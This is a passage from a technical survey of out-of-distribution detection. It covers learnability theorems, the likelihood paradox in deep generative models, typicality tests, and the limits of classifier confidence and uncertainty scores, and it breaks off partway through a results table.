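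Rules that accept an interval on a line have a VC dimension of 2. An interval can contain both, either or neither of two points, but it can't contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. Suppose ID inputs are 1 or 3 with equal probability and every OOD input is 2. An interval that accepts both ID values misses every OOD input, and an interval that accepts only one of them flags half of the ID inputs. The lowest possible risk is the smaller of α and (1 − α)/2, but the linear condition requires 0. The rules are too simple to separate the two supports, so they face the same trade-off as in the overlap example.

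Neural networks of a fixed size normally have a finite VC dimension, so the theorem applies to them. For fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, Fang and colleagues show that some architecture makes detection learnable over all pairs with disjoint supports if and only if the feature space (the set of possible inputs) is finite. If it is finite, larger networks also work. The same condition holds for detectors that apply the MSP or the energy score to a network's output.

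Digital images meet this condition. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10^7398 different images. An algorithm could memorise the ID images it receives and flag everything else. If the ID and OOD supports were disjoint, it would never miss an OOD image, and its false alarms would shrink as it collected more of the possible ID images, so detection is learnable in principle. But if there were m equally likely ID images, the algorithm would need about 3m samples to bring the false-alarm rate down to 5%, which is infeasible when m is very large.

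Other positive results restrict the pairs further. One assumes that only finitely many ID distributions are possible, though each can be paired with any number of OOD distributions. If the feature space is also bounded, detection is learnable exactly when the **compatibility condition** holds. This condition requires that, for every possible ID distribution and every ε > 0, a single available rule has ID risk and OOD risk both within ε of the lowest achievable for every OOD distribution paired with that ID distribution. The same rule must work for all of them because the algorithm can't tell from ID data which one will occur. When the condition holds, the algorithm only needs to identify which ID distribution the samples came from.

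Fang and colleagues consider the finite case realistic because researchers have only finitely many datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This argument is weak because a dataset is a sample, and infinitely many distributions could have produced it.

Another result assumes that an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs spreads over a known region with a density between two positive limits. This prevents OOD inputs from being concentrated at a single point absent from the samples. Detection is then learnable if the class of rules isn't too complex and contains a zero-risk rule for every pair of ID and OOD distributions.

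### Uniform and non-uniform learnability

In Fang and colleagues' definition, ε(n) is the same for every pair, so a developer could calculate the necessary sample size before collecting any data. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability and compare it with a weaker requirement, non-uniform learnability. Under the weaker requirement, the algorithm still eventually stops and returns a rule that is probably close to optimal, but the number of samples it draws can depend on the distribution, and no limit covers all pairs.

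Disjoint supports are not enough even for this weaker kind of learning, even if the algorithm can return any rule. In a simplified version of Garov and Chaudhuri's argument, ID inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, except for a tiny gap around some point y, and every OOD input equals y. If the gap is a millionth wide, 1,000 samples from the full interval would all miss it about 99.9% of the time. The algorithm therefore can't tell where the gap is or whether there is one. To detect OOD inputs reliably wherever the gap might be, it has to be unlikely to accept any particular point. But then it accepts only a small part of the interval on average, so it raises many false alarms if there is no gap.

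Let λ be the algorithm's worst expected risk over all these pairs. Accepting y costs α, so the algorithm can accept any given y with a probability of at most λ/α, once the gap is small enough. If there is no gap, it accepts at most a share λ/α of the interval on average, and its risk is at least (1 − α)(1 − λ/α). This can't be more than λ, which gives

λ ≥ α(1 − α)

With α = 0.1, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below 0.09, while accepting every input has a risk of 0.1.

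Garov and Chaudhuri use the same construction to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that the compatibility condition is enough for learnability if the available rules are learnable in ordinary classification. Their counterexample is the set of rules that accept the whole interval except for one point. This set has a VC dimension of 1, so it is easy to learn from labelled examples of both kinds. For each pair, the set contains a perfect rule, but a learner can't tell from the ID data which one it is.

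The published counterexample doesn't satisfy compatibility as Fang and colleagues define it. It allows any point in the gap to be the OOD input, so one ID distribution comes with many OOD distributions, and no rule in the class excludes all those points. If only the midpoint of each gap is allowed and the ID inputs are spread evenly over the rest of the interval, the example satisfies compatibility and still disproves the conjecture.

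Garov and Chaudhuri also prove a no-free-lunch theorem that limits uniform learning. Suppose 2,000 of 3,000 points are chosen at random as equally likely ID inputs, and the other 1,000 are equally likely OOD inputs. An algorithm with 1,000 samples has seen at most half of the ID points, so it can't distinguish the remaining 1,000 or more from the 1,000 OOD points. Accepting all unseen points gives a risk of α, and flagging them all gives a risk of at least (1 − α)/2. No algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below the smaller of these two values. If the set of pairs permits every such division for arbitrarily many points, the same argument works for any sample size, so detection isn't uniformly learnable.

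*GradPCA* (2025), which proposes a new detector, contains a different theorem under the same name. For any detector and any ID distribution, there is an OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than random guessing. For example, if half of all inputs are OOD and they all lie in the region that the detector accepts, it misclassifies every one of them, so its accuracy can't exceed 50%. If the detector accepts nothing, it misclassifies every ID input instead. The paper therefore defines OOD inputs by the support of the ID distribution, so that an input's status doesn't depend on an unknown OOD distribution. This definition makes the target clearer, but the example with the gap shows that it doesn't make the target learnable.

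Garov and Chaudhuri then look for assumptions that do make detection learnable:

| Assumption about all pairs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID supports also have a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and either the ID or the OOD density is smooth to a known degree | Yes | Yes, if the ID supports also have a known maximum diameter |
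| Disjoint supports and a convex ID support | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, a convex ID support and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum diameter |

"Smooth" here means Hölder continuous. The density f satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C|x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ, so it can't jump. A smooth OOD density that is zero throughout the ID support must also be small nearby. For example, on a line with C = γ = 1, the OOD density at a distance of 0.1 from an ID point is at most 0.1, and less than 1% of OOD inputs can lie within that distance. The algorithm can therefore accept small neighbourhoods around the samples at little risk.

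If the ID density is the smooth one, few ID inputs lie close to the OOD support, so the algorithm can estimate the ID density and accept only regions where it is high. The two assumptions therefore favour different detectors, one based on distance and the other on density.

### Accepting only what cannot be OOD

Several of these positive results rely on one procedure, which Garov and Chaudhuri call the Maximal Zero OOD Risk Procedure. It considers every permitted pair that could have produced the ID samples and accepts a point only if the point lies outside the OOD support of all those pairs. The resulting rule never misses an OOD input, as long as the real pair is among the permitted ones.

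Suppose inputs are numbers, the ID and OOD supports are more than τ = 1 apart, and the ID samples are 0, 1.5 and 4. No OOD input can lie within 1 of any sample, so the procedure accepts everything from −1 to 2.5 and from 3 to 5. It flags 2.8, which is 1.2 from its nearest sample, because the separation assumption allows 2.8 to be OOD when the ID inputs are only 0, 1.5 and 4. But 2.8 may still be an ID input, in which case flagging it is a false alarm.

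More samples reduce these false alarms. Suppose all ID inputs lie in an interval of length 10, divided into ten cells of length 1. One sample anywhere in a cell makes the procedure accept the whole cell, so false alarms can come only from cells without a sample. After 1,000 samples, the expected false-alarm rate is below 0.4% for any ID distribution on the interval.

If the extent of the ID inputs is unknown, no sample size fixed in advance is guaranteed to be enough, because a distribution spread over 10,000 cells needs far more data than one spread over ten. Detection is still non-uniformly learnable. The rule never misses an OOD input, so the algorithm only has to check for false alarms, which it can do by drawing fresh ID inputs until few of them trigger an alarm.

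Similarly, if the ID support is convex, it contains the convex hull of the samples, so no OOD input can lie inside that hull. On a line, a detector that accepts everything between the smallest and largest samples learns quickly. Garov and Chaudhuri consider an ID distribution in the plane with nearly all its probability on the edge of a disc. The hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the edge only at the sampled points, so it misses almost all ID inputs. If the distribution has a density, the edge has probability zero, and the hull covers nearly all the probability once the sample is large enough. But the probability can lie in an arbitrarily thin ring just inside the edge, so no fixed sample size works for all such distributions.

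### Learning from positive examples

*Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) connects OOD detection to an older problem in learning theory. In that problem, an algorithm receives only positive examples of an unknown concept, such as elephants, and must produce a rule that also works on negative ones. In OOD detection, the concept is the ID region, and the designer supplies a class of shapes that this region might have.

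The standard solution accepts only the points that belong to every shape in the class that is consistent with the samples. Garov and Chaudhuri's procedure uses the same cautious idea. Theorists have long known that the standard solution succeeds uniformly if and only if the class of all finite intersections of the shapes has a finite VC dimension.

Intervals pass this test because their intersections are either intervals or empty. Half-planes, the regions on either side of a straight line, fail it. They have a VC dimension of 3, so they are easy to learn from positive and negative examples. But their intersections include convex polygons with any number of sides, which have an infinite VC dimension. With only positive examples, the boundary line could lie just outside the samples on any side, so the cautious rule accepts only the samples' convex hull. This leads to the same problem as at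 the edge of the disc.

Ben-David and colleagues' new result concerns algorithms that must return a rule from the original class. This matters if, for instance, the deployed system can run only detectors of a certain form. In one of their examples, the possible concepts are {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} with i of at least 3. After a sample containing many 1s and 2s and nothing else, the cautious answer is {1, 2}, which is not in the class. An algorithm can instead return {1, 2, i} with i drawn at random from a long list of numbers, so it is unlikely to accept any particular wrong number. Ben-David and colleagues prove that learning under this restriction is possible if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension and always permits this kind of randomization. They also construct a class with a VC dimension of 1 that isn't even non-uniformly learnable under the restriction.

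### Do the assumptions hold for images?

Bounded support holds for images because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. With colour values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, any two CIFAR-10 images are at most √3,072 (about 55) apart. Separation by a known distance τ is much harder to defend. Raising every colour value by 0.05 moves an image by about 2.8 and leaves its label unchanged. Changing every colour value in a 4 × 4 patch by 0.4 moves the image by exactly the same distance, but in a 32 × 32 image such a patch could contain the detail that distinguishes one class from another. A τ large enough to cover ordinary variation in lighting would therefore also cover some images from new classes.

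The number of dimensions is the other obstacle. Garov and Chaudhuri's uniform algorithm divides a ball of radius R in d dimensions into up to (2√d · R/τ)^d cells, and it needs more samples than there are cells. With R = 10τ, the upper limit is 20 cells on a line, 800 in a plane and about 10^18 in ten dimensions. For CIFAR-10 images with a τ of 2.77, the limit is a number with more than 10,000 digits.

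Looseness doesn't fully explain the size of the bound. If the 3,072 values are divided into 384 blocks of eight, and each block is either all 0 or all 1, there are 2^384 possible images, any two of which are at least 2.83 apart. The assumption permits every division of these images into ID and OOD, so by the no-free-lunch argument, an algorithm would need more than 10^115 samples for a meaningful guarantee.

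Real photographs don't look like random blocks, which probably explains much of the gap between theory and practice. Cells that ID inputs never occupy cause no false alarms. If photographs of cats and dogs occupied only 10,000 cells, a million samples would bring the expected false-alarm rate below 0.4%, as in the example on the line. A developer can check how often the rule raises false alarms by testing it on held-out ID images. But no amount of ID data can test the assumption about τ, because it concerns inputs that are missing from the data.

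The smoothness assumptions also have clear exceptions. A broken camera that always sends the same black frame produces an OOD distribution concentrated on a single point, which has no density. The ID distribution likewise has no density if the training images are X-rays stored in colour format. Their three colour values are always equal, so the images lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Removing the duplicate values fixes this case.

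Convexity looks like the worst assumption, because it would make blends of two in-distribution photographs in-distribution as well. Yousefzadeh also found that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training images, so the hull rule applied to pixels would flag them all as out-of-distribution.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that separation may instead hold in the features of a suitably trained network. Features can have fewer dimensions and more meaningful distances. But even with only eight features, the number that preserved accuracy in Bonnasse-Gahot's experiment, the bound for R = 10τ is about 10^14 cells. Features also can't remove an overlap between the input distributions, since a network gives identical inputs identical features. A network can also create an overlap where none existed, by mapping an aeroplane to the same features as a cat. How often this happens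 has to be measured.

### What follows for detectors in use

These theorems concern the worst pair in a large set, while a benchmark tests a handful of pairs, so none of them implies that a particular detector fails on a particular dataset. Garov and Chaudhuri propose that detectors succeed in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, or because typical cases are easier than the worst one. They acknowledge that their own positive results don't explain this success across different applications. An average-case theory might do better, but it would have to specify how likely each kind of OOD input is, which developers don't know.

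The positive theorems also give existing detectors only limited support. Fang and colleagues present their results on networks with softmax and energy scores as theoretical support for the papers that introduced those scores, but the theorems show only that suitable weights exist and that some algorithm can find them from ID samples. The construction uses one network to detect OOD inputs and a separate rule to classify the rest. In practice, the MSP and energy scores normally come from a network trained only to classify, and none of these theorems shows that such a network's weights are suitable for detection.

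Theoretical support is more direct for nearest-neighbour detectors, which flag an input if it is too far from the closest training examples. Fang and colleagues note that such a detector approaches optimal performance in the far-OOD case, where the ID and OOD supports are a fixed distance apart, if the feature space is closed and bounded and the ID classes are themselves learnable. They call it an open question whether near-OOD inputs, which may overlap with the ID distribution, can be detected. Garov and Chaudhuri's results on smooth densities answer part of this question, but only for disjoint supports.

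The theorems do rule out a detector that learns from ID data alone and works against every kind of OOD input. A larger network or ID dataset doesn't change this, but additional information can, such as a justified assumption about which OOD inputs will occur, examples of them as in outlier exposure, or unlabelled inputs from deployment. Training labels may also help, since Garov and Chaudhuri point out that they could carry information about where OOD inputs lie. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) lists formal work from 2024 on the effects of ID labels and of unlabelled data.

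## Whether likelihood, features or confidence can identify novel inputs

A detector built from ID data needs a measurable proxy for novelty. Most methods use the probability density that a model of the training data assigns to an input, the distance of its features from those of the training data, or the classifier's confidence in its label. The learning theorems show that no quantity can detect every kind of OOD input. One of these might still detect the OOD inputs that systems receive in practice, but researchers have found simple cases in which each fails badly.

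### OOD images with higher likelihood

Bishop's 1994 proposal was to estimate the density of the training data and flag inputs where it is low. Deep generative models seemed to make this feasible for images. These models learn the distribution of their training data well enough to produce new examples, and some can also compute the density of a given image, which researchers call its likelihood. A normalizing flow computes it exactly. The flow is an invertible network f that turns an image x into a list of numbers of the same length, and training makes those numbers look like a sample from a standard normal distribution N. The log-likelihood is

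log p(x) = log p_N(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed the likelihoods of new images in bits per dimension. This measure is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of colour values, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the house numbers in SVHN averaged 2.389. Over 3,072 colour values, that gap comes to about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density roughly 10^994 times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, put the AUROC of a detector that flags low likelihoods below 10% for this pair, far worse than guessing.

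The whole range of SVHN likelihoods was shifted upwards, so a few odd images can't explain the result. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a model trained on clothing photographs and tested on handwritten digits, with a model trained on faces and tested on house numbers, and with two other types of generative model. The reversal disappeared when CIFAR-10 and SVHN were swapped, as Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood.

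*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a clear negative correlation between an image's complexity and its likelihood, so simple novel images seem the most likely to be mistaken for familiar ones. This reversal, where novel inputs get higher likelihoods than familiar ones, may be mainly a problem with images, since *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that it is rare in tabular data.

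### Why a better model need not help

One might blame all this on poorly trained models. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain how a perfect model could behave the same way. For a model P_θ and inputs from a distribution Q, the average log-likelihood splits into two parts:

E_Q[log p_θ(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ P_θ) − H(Q)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the model, and H(Q), the entropy of Q, measures how spread out Q is. A large divergence lowers the likelihood of OOD data, but a low entropy raises it, and the second effect can be larger.

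Suppose the ID distribution P is a standard normal in each of 3,072 independent dimensions, and the model matches it exactly. OOD inputs have the same centre but half the standard deviation. Relative to ID inputs, their divergence from P lowers their average log-likelihood by 0.318 per dimension (in natural logarithms), while their lower entropy raises it by 0.693. The net effect is an increase of 0.375 per dimension, or 1,152 in total. The difference between one OOD and one ID log-likelihood has a standard deviation of only about 40, so nearly every OOD input has a higher likelihood than nearly every ID input. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem derive a general bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which guarantees this for at least 99.8% of pairs here.

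This argument may not apply to photographs. If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, a perfect model gives OOD inputs a density of zero, so the reversal can't occur. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) therefore argued that imperfect models are the most likely cause, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that model fit may be part of the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, doubt that the supports are disjoint, because any amount of normally distributed noise would make them overlap. Nobody can settle this by inspecting samples, but it matters less than it seems, because real models are imperfect and improving them doesn't reliably help detection.

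Li and colleagues tested how a model's fit to its training data affects detection. They took the model behind the Mahalanobis score and gradually replaced its estimated covariance matrix with the identity matrix. The model fitted ImageNet features less well as a result, but its AUROC on new classes rose steadily. They also trained flows of several sizes on photographs of faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 images. The worst-fitting flows detected these images poorly, but beyond a certain point a better fit came with a lower AUROC.

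### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument goes further, because it applies to a perfect model in a single dimension. Let x follow a standard normal distribution. The density is 0.399 at x = 0 and 0.0044 at x = 3, so a density detector treats 3 as about 90 times less normal than 0. Now record each input as u = Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The two points become 0.5 and 0.99865. Under a change of coordinates, the density is divided by the rate at which the new coordinate changes with the old one. The rate of change of Φ is the normal density itself, so

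p(u) = p(x) / Φ′(x) = p(x) / p(x) = 1

Every point now has the same density, so density no longer ranks the points. The transformation loses no information, because Φ is invertible and we can recover x from u. If 3 was an anomaly before, it is still an anomaly when written as 0.99865.

A similar map exists for any distribution with a positive density on a convex region, in any number of dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh also show how to produce any desired ranking. In one dimension, the coordinate f(x) = ∫ p(t)/s(t) dt gives each point x the desired density s(x). For inputs with more dimensions, changing one coordinate in this way is enough.

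Fixing the shape of the distribution in advance doesn't solve the problem either. Even if the new coordinates must also follow a standard normal distribution in two or more dimensions, for any two points there is an invertible map that preserves the distribution and swaps their densities. To build it, Le Lan and Dinh first make the distribution uniform. They then rotate a disc containing both points so that the points change places, with the rotation decreasing to zero at the rim. This rotation preserves area, so the distribution stays uniform, and reversing the first step makes it normal again.

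They conclude that relying on density means assuming that a particular representation matters, and that designers should state this assumption. Coordinates can be distorted without anyone intending to fool a detector, because cameras and image formats apply transformations chosen for other purposes. In one example, nearly all pixels are shades of black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but a density detector flags only the grey. The black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many colours as the white ones, so black and white have the same density.

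The argument is limited because digital images have probabilities as well as densities, since their pixel values are whole numbers, and relabelling the images doesn't change their probabilities. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but point out that probabilities depend on which inputs the designer counts as distinct, for example on how finely the colours are rounded. The entropy problem affects both probabilities and densities.

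### Typicality

In a high-dimensional normal distribution, almost no samples come from the centre, although the density is highest there. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suspected that this explained their earlier results, since the model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything like a house number. They proposed flagging inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. For a batch of M inputs, the test accepts if

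| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H(p) | ≤ ε

The entropy H(p) is the average of −log p(x) over ID inputs, and held-out ID batches determine the threshold ε. In the example with half the standard deviation, this test works perfectly because the OOD likelihoods are far higher than those of typical ID inputs.

With real images, the test needed batches of images. The table gives the share of OOD batches it flagged, at false-alarm rates of about 1% to 2%.

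| Glow trained on | OOD images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | Digits (MNIST) | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

A detector in a hospital or a car usually has to check one input at a time, and pooling helps only if the whole batch comes from the same source. Even with large batches, the test missed some OOD data. With CIFAR-100, which contains images of everyday objects in 100 classes, as the OOD data for a CIFAR-10 model, it flagged about 20% of batches of 150. For a model of faces tested on CIFAR-10, the ID and OOD likelihoods peaked at nearly the same value, so no test based on average likelihood can separate such data.

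Li and colleagues object that typicality also depends on an arbitrary choice of statistic. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, samples have a length close to 55.4 and an average coordinate close to 0. The all-zeros point has a typical average but an atypical length. The all-ones point has a typical length, but its average is about 55 standard deviations too high. The likelihood of a standard normal depends only on length, so the typicality test rejects the first point and accepts the second. Because the test uses density, it also depends on the choice of coordinates. After the change from x to u, every point has a log-density of exactly 0, so every input is typical.

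### The ratio that detection requires

What a detector should estimate is the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, with a base rate α,

P(OOD | x) = α · p(x | OOD) / p(x)

Here p(x) is the density of all inputs received in deployment, both ID and OOD. The probability that x is OOD rises with the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID), and a generative model trained on ID data estimates only the denominator.

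Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with ID inputs from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD inputs from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio of OOD to ID density is exp(2x − 2), which is 7.4 at x = 2 and 0.0025 at x = −2, although the ID density is the same at both points. Ranking inputs by their density under a perfect model of the ID data gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Moving the model's centre further left makes its fit arbitrarily bad, but the AUROC rises towards 92.1%, the best possible, because the model then ranks inputs from left to right, as the ratio does.

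A change of coordinates also leaves the ratio unchanged, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. With u = Φ(x), the ID density becomes 1 everywhere and the OOD density becomes exp(2x − 2), so their ratio is the same as before.

Developers rarely know the OOD distribution that belongs in the numerator, so several methods use a second model instead. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe methods that use models of randomly altered training images, a model of 80 million unrelated small images, and ordinary image compression. They show that the entropy of the incoming data cancels out of the average of such a ratio, which may be why these methods do better than likelihood alone. Each method relies on a guess about what OOD inputs look like. So does Bishop's method, which Le Lan and Dinh describe as a ratio with a uniform distribution in the numerator.

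Researchers have proposed many other corrections, and *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) observes that they mostly reduce the model to one or a few numbers derived from the likelihood. Kim and Yoon obtained the right ordering on ten pairs of datasets by adding noise to each image before computing its likelihood. They added more noise to images that were less similar to the training images, measuring similarity with features from a separate network pretrained on a large image collection. The method worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave the flow only the noise. In that version, the flow measures only the amount of noise, and all the information about novelty comes from the other network's features.

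### What a classifier learns

Most detectors in use take their scores from a classifier instead. Li and colleagues argue that some errors will remain whatever score a designer computes from the same classifier. They reason that training adjusts a classifier only to separate its known classes, so it may not preserve the information that would distinguish those classes from everything else. They add that the scores measure either how unusual an input's features are or how uncertain its label is, and that neither is the same as whether the input comes from a different distribution.

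To test the first premise, they trained a network on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10. It classified new images of these with 95% accuracy. They then used dogs as the OOD class. The features of dogs and cats overlapped almost entirely, because the network could separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning how cats differ from dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three known classes with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Dogs are easy to distinguish from cats, so the failure reflects what this network learned rather than the difficulty of the task.

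Networks trained on a thousand classes learn many more distinctions. Li and colleagues measured how much information these networks' features contain by training an "oracle", a linear classifier that receives both ID and OOD features with the correct labels, which no real detector would have. They tested it on other images from the same sources. Even the oracle could not cleanly separate ID images from those in ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes absent from ImageNet-1K. Li and colleagues treat the gap between its AUROC and 100% as irreducible.

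Even when the features contain the necessary information, a detector still has to find it. The Mahalanobis score uses every direction in feature space, though only a few may help with a given kind of OOD input. Li and colleagues found the main directions of variation in the ID and OOD features together and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave the best result. This raised the score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made the score worse at detecting textures and photographs of plants and animals, so choosing the directions required examples of the OOD data. Two refined scores estimate them from ID data instead, but gave little or no improvement on the more modern networks.

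### Confidence and doubt between labels

Classifiers often have low confidence for reasons other than novelty. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, and human annotators have identified the photographs that could correctly have more than one label. A network should have low confidence in any single label for these photographs, even though they come from the training distribution. When Li and colleagues used only these photographs as the ID set and ImageNet-OOD as the OOD set, confidence-based scores had an AUROC of only about 60%.

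Networks also often make the opposite error and assign high confidence to novel inputs. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. For networks trained on ImageNet, confidence in pictures of striped patterns was indistinguishable from confidence in ID images. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three OOD datasets. FPR95 averaged 66.5% for the MSP and more than 60% for three related scores, including energy, so these detectors missed most of the OOD images.

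Results were similar for text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was 96% accurate on its own test data, which came from many genres. By the same measure, the scores missed 95% to 96% of sentence pairs based on image captions. For pairs based on Wikipedia questions, the paper's table lists miss rates of 83% to 88%, but its text reports rates above 92%.

Combining the two kinds of score doesn't reliably help. Adding the MSP to the Mahalanobis score improved detection of textures for some networks, but gave no clear advantage on ImageNet-OOD or on plants and animals. If an OOD image has the same features as an ID image, it also has the same logits, so neither score can separate them.

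### Uncertainty about the model itself

Some researchers hope to separate genuine ambiguity from ignorance. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as with a photograph that shows both a cat and a dog. Epistemic uncertainty is about which model is right, given limited training data. To estimate it, a developer considers many plausible parameter settings, for example by training several networks, and checks how much their predictions differ. In terms of entropy,

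total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + their disagreement

Suppose two equally plausible models classify a photograph of an aeroplane. One gives "cat" a probability of 90% and the other 10%. Their average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The remaining 0.53 bits are epistemic uncertainty. If both models give 50% for another photograph, all of the uncertainty is aleatoric.

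Li and colleagues point out that disagreement between models shrinks as ID data accumulate. With enough photographs of cats and dogs, only one of the two models remains plausible, and the epistemic uncertainty about the aeroplane falls to zero, even though the aeroplane is as foreign to the training data as before. Epistemic uncertainty therefore does not measure novelty. They demonstrated the effect with a final layer trained to separate aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using a standard approximation to estimate the range of plausible parameters. As the training set grew, that range narrowed and detection got worse, until it was close to that of a single model.

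This is convincing for a single linear layer, because a large and varied dataset can fully determine its parameters. It is less clear for whole networks, because two networks can agree on every possible photograph of a cat or dog and disagree about aeroplanes, and no amount of ID data would distinguish them. But they may not disagree, since networks trained in the same way may make the same mistake.

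### Is the argument too strong?

A quantity can help detect novel inputs even if it doesn't measure novelty itself. The confidence-based scores in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark reached AUROCs of 85% to 91% on far-OOD images, so confidence and novelty must be related. Li and colleagues' examples show that this relationship fails for some inputs, and their averages suggest that such inputs are common on harder datasets. They recommend estimating the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but this also requires the missing numerator, which ID data can't supply. The other remedies they discuss, such as outlier exposure or an extra class for "anything else", depend on which examples are chosen.

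The word "irreducible" is also too strong, because the oracle is linear and a nonlinear score, such as the Mahalanobis score, can sometimes separate inputs that the oracle cannot. Suppose a feature lies between −1 and 1 for ID inputs and is equally often −3 or 3 for OOD inputs. Any linear score then has an AUROC of only 50%, though distance from the centre separates the two groups perfectly. The oracle's error is therefore an estimate of what the features lack, and a more flexible classifier might do better. Even so, no real detector matched the oracle in Li and colleagues' experiments on model size.

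It also uses only the last layer of features, and earlier layers may retain information that the last one has lost. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) computed confidence scores at every layer of several networks. The last layer was usually the best single layer, but averaging the scores of several layers improved detection with CLIP, the model trained on pairs of images and text. A method that chooses the layers without OOD data cut the average FPR95 on four datasets from 45.6% to 29.0% for one version of CLIP. It cut the average from 42.3% to 30.7% for another version, but the result on one of the four datasets got worse.

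Combining layers changed little for networks trained as ordinary classifiers, which are the networks Li and colleagues' argument addresses. These networks' earlier layers may still contain useful information, because Meza De la Jara and colleagues passed each layer's features through the network's existing final stage, which was trained only on the last layer's features. An oracle trained separately on each layer would be a better test.

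Pretraining on broad data is the most promising reply. DINOv2 was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images, so it didn't learn only what separates a fixed list of classes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used its features without further training and scored images by their distance to the nearest ImageNet training images. The average FPR95 was 29.3% on four standard OOD datasets and 8.9% on two that contain images very similar to the ID classes, compared with 54.2% and 77.2% for a competing model trained on images and text. When they trained DINOv2 further on ImageNet's labels, detection got worse on three of the four standard datasets. That fits Li and colleagues' first premise, since learning to separate the known classes appears to have removed something useful for detecting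 others.

Li and colleagues agree that pretraining helps but expect some errors to remain. With the largest DINOv2 model, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 percentage points below 100%, and this gap had narrowed very slowly as networks grew. The best available detector scored well below the oracle.

They also found that some of the apparent gains came from earlier training on the test images. Among 54 networks, those first trained on the larger collection ImageNet-21K were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD than others with similar accuracy. ImageNet-OOD consists of images from ImageNet-21K, so these networks had already learned from them. This may help with detecting known kinds of OOD input, but it is poor evidence about inputs that nobody has seen before.

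### Models trained on a single domain

The first premise suggests that detectors should do worst when all the training classes come from a single domain, such as satellite images or tissue samples. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers trained this way. If every training image is an X-ray, the features that identify it as an X-ray don't help identify which disease it shows. A classifier can discard them, and may then confidently diagnose a disease from a photograph of a cat. Yang and colleagues' own example is a network that labels Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur because it ignores his colour.

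They turn this into a theorem. Suppose an input consists of domain features x_d and class features x_y, which are independent of each other. The network produces a representation z, and training minimises

I(x; z) − β I(z; y)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, y is the label, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours discarding information about the input, and the second favours keeping what predicts the label. Since x_d doesn't help predict the label, the best representation z that still determines y contains no information about x_d, so I(x_d; z) = 0. Yang and colleagues call this domain feature collapse.

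The assumptions are strong. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly minimise this quantity, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not happen. If the mutual information is an average over the training images, it also doesn't determine how the network responds to images from other sources. Yang and colleagues don't measure the mutual information directly, so the evidence for collapse comes from how well detectors work.

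They trained networks on 11 single-domain datasets, holding out a third of the classes in each. They used the held-out classes as OOD inputs from the same domain, and collections such as handwritten digits, house numbers and textures as OOD inputs from other domains. The table gives FPR95 for one type of network, averaged over all the datasets except the rock dataset.

| Detector | New classes, same domain | Other domains |
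|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.8% | 38.9% |
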